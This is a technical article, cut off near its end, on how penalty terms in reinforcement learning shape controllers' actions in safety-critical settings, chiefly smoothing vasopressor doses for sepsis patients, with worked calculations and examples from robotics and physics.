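# Regularisation terms in reinforcement learning for safety-critical use

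## What a regularisation term is and where it is added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that bring high reward over time. A regularisation term, or penalty term, is a quantity that designers add to the reward or the training loss to discourage some kind of behaviour. Designers of agents for hospitals, buildings, aircraft and robots use these terms because the behaviour that scores best in training can be unacceptable in practice. For example, an agent might jump from giving no drug to giving the maximum dose, or reverse a motor command many times a second.

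### The objective, without and with a penalty

Suppose a controller treats an intensive care patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it picks a new dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Four hours is the usual interval. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier sepsis studies, eleven of which used it.

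The *state* is the information the controller has about the patient when it chooses an action. Sun and Tang build theirs from 38 features such as vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number received after each action; in their set-up it is 100 if the patient survives to the end of the record and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that comes ten steps later counts for about 90. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

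Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Regularised training subtracts something at each step:

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,h_t\big)\Big]$$

Here h measures the unwanted behaviour, and the weight λ sets how much task reward the controller should give up to reduce it, even if the designer did not choose λ with that trade-off in mind. If h is the absolute change in dose since the previous step and λ is 10, a jump of 0.8 units lowers the reward by 8 points. If survival adds 100 points, the controller should make that jump only if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 8 percentage points.

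*Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021) studies this objective in a general form, with τ in place of λ. Its h depends on the current state and the policy's action probabilities in that state. A penalty on dose changes fits that form only if the state includes the previous dose. Otherwise, the controller incurs penalties for jumps in dose that it cannot detect.

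### Why return alone permits abrupt actions

The plain objective does not include the previous action, so two treatment plans with the same survival rate have the same return, even if one holds the dose steady and the other swings it up and down. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard training formulation does not account for smoothness. They showed the consequence with a deliberately easy task. The agent sees its distance from a target and can move that distance in one step, so the ideal action equals the distance it sees. Agents trained on reward alone instead learned something close to a two-position switch, and oscillated around the target.

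Errors in the Q-values worsen the problem. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Increasing the Action Gap*. An agent can eat cake, for a reward of 1 and an even chance of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain for no reward. The bad state's value is chosen so that the true Q-value is 0 for abstaining and −ε, slightly lower, for eating. An estimate that is wrong by only slightly more than ε reverses the ranking. The agent then switches from always abstaining to eating cake at every opportunity, even though the resulting loss of return is less than 2ε.

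The same can happen with doses. Suppose the estimated Q-values of no drug and of the top dose are 80.1 and 80.0 at noon, and 80.0 and 80.1 at four o'clock. The estimates have barely changed, but the recommendation has switched from no drug to the top dose. How often rankings flip depends on the agent. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in agents learning Atari games, the top-ranked action changed in roughly 10% of states after a single training update. These changes were between successive versions of a policy, not between consecutive doses for one patient, but a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced them substantially, which suggests that near-ties are part of the cause.

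Where the dose can take any value in a range, there is a formula for the sensitivity. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, start from the fact that at the best action the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. Differentiating that condition gives, for a single state variable s and a single action a,

$$\frac{da^*}{ds}=-\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}$$

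The numerator is how fast the slope changes with the state, and the denominator is how sharply Q curves around its peak. If the curvature halves, the same small change in the patient moves the best dose twice as far. When Q is nearly flat, even trivial changes in state can therefore change the dose a lot. The formula requires a properly curved peak, which Lee and colleagues found in only 14 to 47% of the states that ordinary agents visited, so it explains why doses tend to jump but does not predict every jump.

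Abrupt behaviour can also be optimal, even without estimation error. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) considers systems in which an action's effect is proportional to its size and the reward does not penalise the action itself. The quantity to maximise is then linear in the action, so it is highest at one end of the allowed range. The best controller stays at one limit and switches to the other when the slope changes sign. In the paper's experiments, standard agents free to choose intermediate actions often settled on the limits anyway.

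### Sudden actions and extreme actions

A *sudden* action differs greatly from the one just before it. An *extreme* action is dangerously large or small for the current state, regardless of the previous action. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. The table shows two invented sequences of norepinephrine (a common vasopressor) doses, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The patient would do well on any steady dose between 0.05 and 0.40.

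| | 0 h | 4 h | 8 h | 12 h | 16 h | 20 h | Largest change | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Controller B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

Controller A keeps the dose within the acceptable range but changes it suddenly at every step, while Controller B raises it gradually to an extreme level. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, note that clinicians usually regard doses above 0.5 as high and rarely go beyond 1.0. They also explain that sudden changes like A's are dangerous because norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once. A fast drop can cause acute low blood pressure, and a fast rise can cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Sudden changes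 are less risky with intravenous fluids, which have a half-life of hours. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, therefore treat a sudden change of vasopressor dose as a major clinical hazard in its own right.

Whether a dose is extreme depends on the patient's state. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes a cost function that penalises doses above fixed limits, such as 2,000 millilitres of intravenous fluid in four hours, but notes that the safe maximum dose of vasopressors may be zero for a patient who cannot tolerate them. A penalty on sudden dose changes has a similar problem, because a patient who collapses may need a large change immediately, and the penalty would apply to it too.

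### The three places where a term can enter

Many agents have two neural networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates their Q-values. Each network has its own training loss, so a designer can add a penalty to the reward, the actor's loss or the critic's loss.

A regularisation term in the reward changes the return that the agent maximises. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), the heating and cooling controller loses reward for discomfort, electricity use and, with its own weight, the total change in its settings since the previous step. Because the critic learns from these rewards, its Q-values come to include future penalties, so the agent can accept a small change now to avoid a bigger one later.

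A term in the actor loss acts directly on the mapping from states to actions. Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, write the conventional version as

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{actor}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi_\theta(s')-\pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2\big]$$

where s and s′ are consecutive states and θ stands for the actor's parameters. The actor pays for giving different answers at neighbouring moments, while the critic goes on estimating the unpenalised return.

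A regularisation term in the critic loss acts on the estimated Q-values and affects actions only through them. Lee and colleagues, for instance, penalise a critic whose slope changes sharply between similar states. Jia and colleagues also add their sepsis penalty to the critic loss. Their agent scores a short list of doses and recommends the one with the highest Q-value, so it has no separate actor and no actor loss to which the penalty could be added.

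Where to add a penalty is a separate choice from which penalty to use. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) uses a single framework that adds a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour to both the critic's and the actor's updates, or only to the actor's if the penalty's weight in the critic's update is set to zero. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the smoothness term from the reward to the actor loss when training a humanoid robot, on the grounds that the reward version suppressed fast movements the robot needed.

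### Constraints, filters and the word "regularisation"

A regularisation term penalises a behaviour, but the agent will still choose that behaviour when the extra return outweighs the penalty. A *constraint* sets a limit d on the expected value of some unwanted quantity, and the agent maximises the return within that limit. One system can use both. In the sepsis controller of *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), the reward penalises vasopressor use, while a separate safety constraint applies to blood lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The two forms are mathematically close, and training can turn one into the other by adjusting the penalty's weight.

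Some designers alter the action after the policy has chosen it. A filter can average the last few outputs, or a limiter can stop the dose from rising by more than 0.1 per step. A limiter guarantees a bound on the executed change, which a penalty does not. But the policy itself remains as abrupt as before, and it may have been trained with its commands taking full effect. Mysore and colleagues tried filters on neural-network controllers for a drone and found that the filters behaved inconsistently, so they used penalties during training instead.

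The name "regularisation" comes from supervised learning, where a model trained on labelled examples can overfit, meaning that it matches the training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The usual remedy is a penalty on large network parameters. Lakhani and Pienaar (2025) observe in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* that the idea carries over only loosely to reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed set of right answers to overfit and designers often introduce the terms by rule of thumb. In reinforcement learning, the word also covers terms that promote exploration, typically by rewarding randomness in the choice of action (entropy regularisation), and terms that encode safety rules or penalise particular actions. A hospital told that an agent "uses regularisation" therefore needs to know which quantity is penalised before it can tell whether the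 term discourages jumps in dose.

### Measuring abruptness

The simplest measure is the largest one-step change, $\max_t |a_t-a_{t-1}|$, which Jia and colleagues compute for each patient in their 2020 study. It suits medicine because one bad jump in dose is enough to do harm, but it depends on how the designer has divided up doses and time. The agent in Jia and colleagues' study chooses among five dose levels, each represented by its median, which is 0.27 for the second highest level and 0.786 for the highest. A real rise from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses the boundary between these two levels and so registers as a change of 0.516. In Sun and Tang's data, the recorded vasopressor action is the maximum dose within the interval, so a nurse's series of small increases over four hours can appear as one large increase.

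Engineers more often report a score based on frequency. A Fourier transform splits the sequence of actions into regular oscillations, from slow to fast, and Mysore and colleagues combine these into

$$\mathrm{Sm}=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency of the i-th oscillation, $M_i$ its amplitude, n the number of oscillations and $f_s$ the sampling frequency, meaning the number of actions per unit of time. Lower is smoother. Since frequency multiplies amplitude, an oscillation that reverses at every step adds ten times as much to the score as one of equal amplitude that takes twenty steps per cycle. They preferred this to looking for a peak in the spectrum because neural-network controllers often spread their oscillation over many frequencies with no distinct peak.

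Ko and colleagues still used a score of this kind in 2026. Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing its values between tasks, and comparing them between papers is no more reliable. For TD3 on a pendulum-balancing task, Mysore and colleagues report 0.044 and Ko and colleagues report 2.3. Differences in training are unlikely to explain all of this fiftyfold gap, so the scaling of the score probably differs too. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) pairs the score with the average one-step change, which is easier to interpret, but a rare jump in a long record has little effect on it.

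None of these measures detects an extreme action that stays constant. A controller that holds the dose at 1.05 for a week gets zero, the best possible score, on all of them.

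## How the shape of a penalty changes the chosen action

Two penalties on changes in dose can have the same weight and still lead to very different doses. A squared penalty reduces the size of every change, an absolute penalty prevents small changes, and a threshold penalty affects only large ones.

### One decision under three penalties

Suppose the previous action was p, and without a penalty the agent would now choose a\*. Let the loss from choosing some other action a be (a − a\*)². This is a reasonable stand-in for lost return, because a smooth Q-value falls off roughly with the square of the distance from its peak. The agent then minimises

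$$(a-a^*)^2+\lambda\,h(a-p)$$

where h is the penalty on the change. In the worked numbers, p is 0 and a\* is 0.786, the median of the highest dose level in Jia and colleagues' 2020 sepsis study.

With a squared penalty, h = (a − p)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a − a\*) + 2λ(a − p) = 0, so

$$a=\frac{a^*+\lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

With a squared penalty, the chosen dose is a weighted average of the previous dose and the dose the agent would choose without the penalty. At λ = 1, it is exactly halfway between them, at 0.393. The agent still changes the dose a little however large λ is, because the squared penalty is almost flat around zero.

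An absolute penalty, h = |a − p|, has no flat part. It rises at the rate λ from the very start of a move, while the task loss initially falls at the rate 2|a\* − p|. Moving at all is worthwhile only if the second rate is higher, so

$$a=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } |a^*-p|\le \lambda/2\\[2pt] a^*-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(a^*-p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent either does not move or makes the move it would make without the penalty, shortened by λ/2. At λ = 1 the dose is 0.286, and at λ = 1.572 or higher it is 0.

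A threshold penalty (or hinge penalty) is zero until the change |a − p| exceeds a threshold c, then rises linearly: h = max(0, |a − p| − c). The sepsis agent of Jia and colleagues uses a threshold of 0.75; the calculations here use 0.5 to show the effect more clearly. If the agent would make a change smaller than c without the penalty, the penalty has no effect. If the change would be larger, the penalty shortens it by λ/2, but never to less than c, because the penalty is already zero at c.

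| λ | Squared | Absolute | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.500 |

At low weights, the shape of the penalty hardly matters. At high weights, the absolute penalty keeps the dose constant, the squared penalty keeps it nearly constant, and the threshold penalty still lets the agent change it in jumps of exactly 0.5. The same pattern appears outside control problems. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* fits 100 equations with only 30 unknowns, which makes some error unavoidable, and compares the errors each penalty leaves. The absolute penalty leaves many errors at zero and some large ones, the squared penalty leaves many moderate errors, and the threshold penalty leaves many errors right at the threshold. A designer who sets a threshold on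 dose changes should therefore expect many changes just below it, and should choose a threshold at which changes of that size are acceptable.

The shape of the penalty also affects how much noise in the Q-values reaches the chosen dose. If errors in the Q-values make a\* fluctuate by less than λ/2 around the current dose, the absolute penalty removes the fluctuation. The squared penalty passes on a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of it, and the threshold penalty passes on all of it.

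How far a given λ moves the dose depends on how sharply the Q-value curves. If the task loss is κ(a − a\*)² instead, the squared-penalty answer becomes (κa\* + λp)/(κ + λ). When κ is small, the Q-values of different doses are nearly equal, and the penalty keeps the dose close to its previous value. When κ is large, the right dose matters more, and the same penalty has little effect. This is useful because small changes in the patient's state cause the largest unnecessary jumps in dose when the Q-values are nearly flat.

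Robot designers often combine penalties of different shapes. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, uses a squared penalty on the change in action and a threshold penalty on joint positions outside soft limits. *Shape Your Body* (2026) applies both shapes to joint speed, with a squared term weighted at 0.0004 and a threshold term weighted at 5 that starts at 90% of the joint's maximum speed. For a joint turning at 10 radians per second, the squared term is 0.04. Exceeding the threshold by 0.1 radians per second adds 0.5. The squared term therefore gently discourages speed in general, and the threshold term acts almost as a hard limit.

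### What trained agents do over many steps

The algebra above covers a single decision. If the agent applied it every four hours at λ = 1, with the same a\* each time, the squared penalty would give doses of 0.393, 0.590, 0.688 and so on towards 0.786. The absolute penalty would give 0.286 and then no further change, because the remaining gap of 0.5 is exactly λ/2. An agent that looks ahead does better, because it weighs the one-time penalty for a move against the loss from a wrong dose, which recurs at every step. If it had to choose one dose for the next six steps under the absolute penalty, it would choose 0.703.

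In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) tested whether reinforcement-learning agents find such rules for themselves. Their agents trade an asset whose return is partly predictable. The action is the change in the amount held, and the agents lose reward for trading and, in two of the three problems, for holding large positions. The researchers chose these problems because optimal or near-optimal strategies were already known for comparison.

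With a squared trading cost, the best rule moves the holding a fixed fraction of the way to a target at each step. At the paper's settings, this fraction is about 42%, compared with 23% if the agent considers only one step, so looking ahead makes it move further each time. With an absolute cost, the best rule is not to trade while the holding is within a band around the target. The trained agents learned both patterns. Across 16 agents, the average reward was 0.665 with the squared cost, against 0.681 for the known solution, and 0.241 with the absolute cost, against 0.254. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the averages fell to 0.596 and 0.181. The derivations therefore describe what agents learn under good conditions, but less exactly when the reward is noisy, as it is in medicine.

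The third set-up has an absolute trading cost and a hard cap on the holding, but no penalty on holdings below the cap. The best rule is to keep the holding fixed until the forecast passes a threshold, then jump straight to the cap. The absolute penalty makes changes rare, but they can still be large. A vasopressor controller with the same rule would leave the dose unchanged for hours, then move it from one end of the range to the other.

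### Splitting a jump into steps

Suppose the dose has to rise from 0 to 0.786 eventually, and the agent can do it in one jump or in n equal steps. Under a squared penalty, n steps cost

$$n\,\lambda\left(\frac{0.786}{n}\right)^2=\frac{0.618\,\lambda}{n}$$

Under an absolute penalty with weight λ, n steps of size 0.786/n incur a total penalty of n × λ × 0.786/n, which is 0.786λ for any n. A threshold penalty is zero if each step is at or below the threshold.

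| Number of steps | Size of each step | Squared | Absolute | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.618λ | 0.786λ | 0.286λ |
| 2 | 0.393 | 0.309λ | 0.786λ | 0 |
| 6 | 0.131 | 0.103λ | 0.786λ | 0 |

Going slowly also has a price, because the patient spends longer on the wrong dose. Using the same task loss as before, a stop at 0.393 on the way adds 0.154. Under the squared penalty, two equal steps save 0.309λ, so they beat a single jump once λ is above 0.5. Under the threshold penalty, the agent's best two-step plan is to go to 0.5 and then to 0.786, which adds a loss of 0.082 and is worthwhile once λ is above 0.29. Under the absolute penalty the stop saves nothing, so a single jump is always better. (Discounting changes this slightly, since later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, six steps cost 0.767λ.)

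The squared penalty favours gradual change at every scale, the threshold penalty favours it only until each step fits under the threshold, and the absolute penalty does not favour it. The absolute penalty does discourage reversing direction, because it adds up all the movement up and down. Boyd and colleagues show the difference on a noisy signal that contains a few real, sharp jumps. Squared smoothing removes the noise but blurs the jumps, while absolute smoothing removes much of the noise and keeps the jumps.

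A fixed penalty for any change, regardless of size, favours one large change over several small ones, because splitting a change into n steps multiplies the total penalty by n. It suits problems where each intervention is a burden whatever its size. *Timing is Everything* (2022) presents a method for such problems, in which one part of the system learns when to act and another learns which action to take. For a drug that is dangerous when the dose changes sharply, a fixed penalty would encourage the large jumps that the designer wants to prevent.

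The two invented controllers from the previous section show how much the penalty depends on its shape. Controller A swings between 0.40 and 0.05, and Controller B climbs steadily to 1.05. Over the five changes, the squared penalty is 0.61λ for A and 0.11λ for B, and the absolute penalty is 1.75λ for A and 0.75λ for B. A penalty that applies only to changes above 0.5 is zero for both, because even A's swings are only 0.35 each.

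### Choosing from a short list of doses

Many medical agents choose from a few fixed doses, so they cannot shorten a jump slightly. They can only switch to another dose on the list. Suppose the previous dose was 0, and the Q-values without a penalty are 80.0 for no drug, 81.5 for a dose of 0.27, and 82.0 for a dose of 0.786. With an absolute penalty on this one decision, the agent compares

$$80.0,\qquad 81.5-0.27\lambda,\qquad 82.0-0.786\lambda$$

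The agent chooses the top dose until the penalty weight λ reaches 0.5/0.516, or about 0.97. It then jumps to a dose of 0.27 and stays there until λ is more than five times larger, at 5.6, when it switches to no drug. In general, the penalty changes the choice between two actions only when the difference in their weighted penalties exceeds the difference in their Q-values.

With a squared penalty, the agent switches actions at weights of 0.92 and 20.6, so it picks the middle dose over a much wider range of weights. With a threshold at 0.5, the agent switches to 0.27 at a weight of 1.75 and never gives up treatment, because moving to 0.27 incurs no penalty. Over many patients, the effect of raising the weight λ looks smoother, because the gaps in Q-values differ from state to state and the switches therefore happen at different weights.

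The *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, depends on how the designer wrote the task reward. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares versions of the reward for the same goal-reaching task. The action gap was about 0.0024 when the agent received a reward only at the goal, and 0.0485 when it lost a point for every step before reaching it. A difference of 0.01 between the two actions' penalties could reverse the choice in the first version but not in the second. A penalty weight that works in one paper is therefore a poor guide to what will work in another with a different reward.

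Discounting also shrinks a penalty that arrives several steps after the action that caused it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies penalties for entering a failure state and finds a minimum size above which the best policy avoids failure whenever it still can. That minimum depends on the discount rate and on how long the system takes to fail. A penalty on a jump in dose avoids this delay because it applies at the same step as the jump.

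Once the penalty is part of the reward, the Q-values also include later penalties, so splitting a dose change into smaller steps can again affect the choice of action. If the patient will eventually need 0.786, going through 0.27 first incurs a total of 0.339λ under the squared penalty, against 0.618λ for a direct jump. Under the absolute penalty, both routes total 0.786λ, so the agent has no reason to go through the middle dose first.

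In *Lazy-MDPs*, Ferret, Geist and Pietquin (2022) let the agent leave any decision to a default policy and deliberately penalise it whenever it acts for itself. The agent should therefore intervene only where its own choice is better than the default by more than the penalty, which focuses it on the critical decisions.

### Why the agent must know the previous action

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this assumption, called the *Markov property*, can fail if the designer leaves something out of the state. With a penalty on dose changes, the property fails if the state omits the previous dose, because two situations that look identical to the agent can then bring different rewards for the same action.

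Two patients have the same vital signs, and each would do best on a dose of 0.393. One is on 0 and the other on 0.786. With a squared penalty on the change in dose and λ = 1, an agent that knows the previous dose moves the first patient to 0.197 and the second to 0.590, halving both jumps. An agent that does not know the previous dose has to give both patients the same dose. If it meets the two cases equally often, the dose with the lowest average loss is 0.393, the same dose it would have chosen with no penalty. The penalty then lowers the agent's reward but does not change its behaviour. If most of its patients had been on low doses, the penalty would have lowered the dose it chose for every patient, including those already on high doses.

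The remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) does this for a tank-control problem. The chance of incurring a cost depended on earlier actions as well as the time, so adding those actions to the state restored the Markov property. Chaouki and colleagues include the current holding in the state of their trading problems, so the state and the chosen action together determine the size of the change. If the penalty is on the last change in dose, adding the previous dose to the state is enough.

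### When doing nothing becomes the best policy

A penalty on changes is zero when the agent repeats its previous action. If the weight λ is high enough, no improvement in the task can outweigh the penalty for a change, and the best policy is to do nothing. Suppose that survival is worth 100 points, as in Sun and Tang's set-up. Under an absolute penalty, raising the dose from 0 to 0.786 incurs a penalty of more than 100 points once λ is above 127. The agent should then not raise the dose, even if doing so would turn certain death into certain survival. Under a squared penalty, making the same increase in six equal steps incurs more than 100 points only when λ is above 971. A threshold penalty is zero for small steps, so no weight makes the agent passive as long as small steps are enough to help the patient.

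An agent can also become passive at a penalty weight where acting would be better. Early in training it has not yet learned to earn the task reward, but it can reduce its penalties at once by keeping still. *RMA* (2021) reports that a four-legged robot being trained to walk on varied terrain learned to stay in place because of the penalties on joint movement. The researchers started again with very small penalty weights and raised them gradually. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same failure and a similar remedy, multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during training. Since robots trained in this way can walk under the full penalties, the robots that stood still probably did so because learning had stalled, not because standing still was the best available policy.

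Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a squared penalty on the difference between consecutive actions. Strong smoothing needs a large weight, and a large weight from the start can keep the policy from choosing rewarding actions. They therefore use λk/K, where k is the number of steps so far and K the total planned, so that the agent learns the task first and smooths its actions later. This helps with the trap but not with a final weight that is simply too high, because the agent ends its training under that weight. (How designers find a suitable λ is a separate matter.)

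*RLVP* (2026) gives the extreme case, in agents that issue commands. When trained with only a penalty and no reward for the outcome, the agents fell into what the paper calls the inaction trap and had no successes in any training run. It recommends penalising specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main signal.

A penalty weight can do harm well before it stops the agent from acting, and the harm may appear only in difficult cases. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) compares six weights, from 0 to 100, for a squared penalty on a four-legged robot's corrections to a learned gait. Every policy did well on nearly flat ground. Weights above 10 made the robot worse at high steps and steep slopes, where it needed large corrections, while weights below 0.001 let it succeed with gaits that no longer resembled the learned one. Testing only on easy terrain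 would have missed the harm from high weights, just as testing only on stable patients could miss the harm from a strong penalty on dose changes.

### The calorimeter experiment

In a small particle physics experiment, the penalty's effect ranged from negligible at a low weight to nearly stopping the agent at a high one. Angloher, Banik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to tune the extremely cold detectors that the CRESST experiment uses to search for dark matter. Each agent sets a heater and an electric current. The agents changed these settings after every test pulse. One likely reason was that several settings were equally good, so the neural network's random starting values determined which one the agent picked. The researchers added a penalty on jumps and studied it in a toy problem.

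The toy agent moves around a square box, and each action is the position it jumps to next. One of three target lines is active at each step, in a repeating cycle, and the reward is highest on the active line. All points on a line are equally good, so the reward does not favour a short jump to the next line over a long diagonal one. The state contains the agent's current position, which is its previous action, and a number that identifies the active line. The penalty is the squared distance between consecutive positions, multiplied by a weight ω.

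| Weight (λ) | Behaviour of the trained agent |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Practically the same as without the penalty |
| 0.01 | Jumps almost straight across from line to line |
| 0.1 | Jumps straighter still, but stops slightly off the target lines |
| 1.0 | Stays close to the central line and no longer follows the target |

In theory, where many positions are equally good, even the smallest weight should make the agent choose the shortest jump, because the gap in Q-values between those positions is zero. A weight of 0.001 did not have this effect. Angloher and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary penalty on large network parameters, which influenced training more than the jump penalty did. A penalty therefore has to be large enough to exceed the gap in Q-values and to avoid being outweighed by other influences on training.

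The result at 1.0 is close to the mathematical prediction. Suppose the lines are parallel and evenly spaced, and the agent moves a distance y from the centre towards each outer line. Over one cycle it makes two jumps of length y and one of length 2y, for a total penalty of 6λy². It also gets y closer to each outer line, for a total gain of 2y. The gain minus the penalty is greatest at y = 1/(6λ), or about 0.17 at λ = 1, in a box that extends 1 unit from its centre. At that weight, staying near the middle is the best policy under the penalised reward, and longer training would not have changed this.

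The experiment is only an illustration, because the researchers judged the behaviour from drawn paths and gave no figures for the size of the jumps or the loss of reward. In their full detector simulation, small weights also had no visible effect and large ones hampered the agent's exploration, so they settled on 0.1. The paper describes the penalty in that simulation as the plain distance between settings, whereas the toy problem used the squared distance. For a jump of 0.1, the plain distance is ten times the square, so a weight of 0.1 deters small adjustments much more strongly in the simulation than in the toy problem. When the researchers trained agents on the real detectors, they used no jump penalty in four of the six runs and a weight of 0.01 in the other two.

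## A second penalty term against sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In a 2020 study, Jia and colleagues trained a sepsis agent of an existing design and found that it often recommended going from no vasopressor to the highest dose level, or back, in one step. They then added a threshold penalty on dose changes to the training loss and gave the agent a new input about recent dosing. The share of patients with at least one such jump fell from 35% to 8%. It is uncertain how much of this fall the penalty caused, because the team did not test the two changes separately and because the penalty, as printed, gives the training algorithm no signal to learn from.

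### How the team arrived at the penalty

Doctors and nurses normally raise or lower norepinephrine gradually because it acts fast. In the 2021 journal version, Jia and colleagues list further harms from a sudden change. A sharp drop in dose can lead to a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise can lead to a stroke, raised pressure inside the skull or fluid in the lungs.

The list is part of a hazard analysis by two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers. They used SHARD, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if each step of a process were omitted, done unnecessarily, done late or done wrongly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. A wrong single dose is therefore a separate hazard from a sudden change.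 The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes work on extreme underdosing and overdosing by a team that included clinicians from Imperial College London.

The team found nineteen possible causes of a sudden change. Many, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's calculation error, have nothing to do with machine learning. Five lie in the agent's design. Two of these led directly to the alterations, namely that the state might lack information the agent needs and that the training loss might be unsuitable. The team derived safety requirements from the causes. The main one is that sudden changes in recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Two supporting requirements are that the state must contain enough information to control sudden changes and that the loss must penalise hazardous behaviour.

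### The patients and the original agent

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. Jia and colleagues selected adults with a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure. They trained on 20,938 patients, used 2,149 to adjust settings and kept 2,160 for testing. Each record is a series of four-hour steps. In the doctoral thesis *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) explains that four hours is long enough for the dose to change and allows a direct comparison with earlier work, though no interval is the right one.

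At each step the agent picks one of 25 combinations, made up of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor. Level 0 is no drug, and the other levels are quarters of the non-zero doses that clinicians gave. The vasopressor levels, in micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent, are:

| Level | Median dose | Range of doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no drug |
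| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.08 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.201 to 0.449 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.45 to 1.005 |

The design of the agent follows Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. A neural network takes in the patient's features and produces a Q-value for each of the 25 combinations, and the agent recommends the combination with the highest Q-value. Training uses recorded steps only. For each step, it compares the Q-value of the action that the clinician took with a target:

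$$Q_{\text{target}}=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta'\big)$$

The target is the reward at this step plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next step. The main network, with parameters θ, selects that action. A second copy of the network, with older parameters θ′, provides that action's Q-value, which reduces overestimation. The basic loss is the squared difference between the target and Q(s, a; θ).

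The reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Smaller rewards during treatment depend on the patient's condition. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score subtracts 0.125, and a rise in blood lactate subtracts up to 2. No term in the reward depends on the dose or on how fast it changes. Jia and colleagues kept this scheme but counted deaths within 90 days, not just deaths in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to survive choose to go home. They also dropped the feature that recorded the number of previous treatment steps.

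Raghu and colleagues had already added one regularisation term to the loss. It penalises Q-values above 20 or below −20, which are implausible when most of the return comes from a final reward of 15 or −15. Jia and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda_1\max\big(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-20,\;0\big)$$

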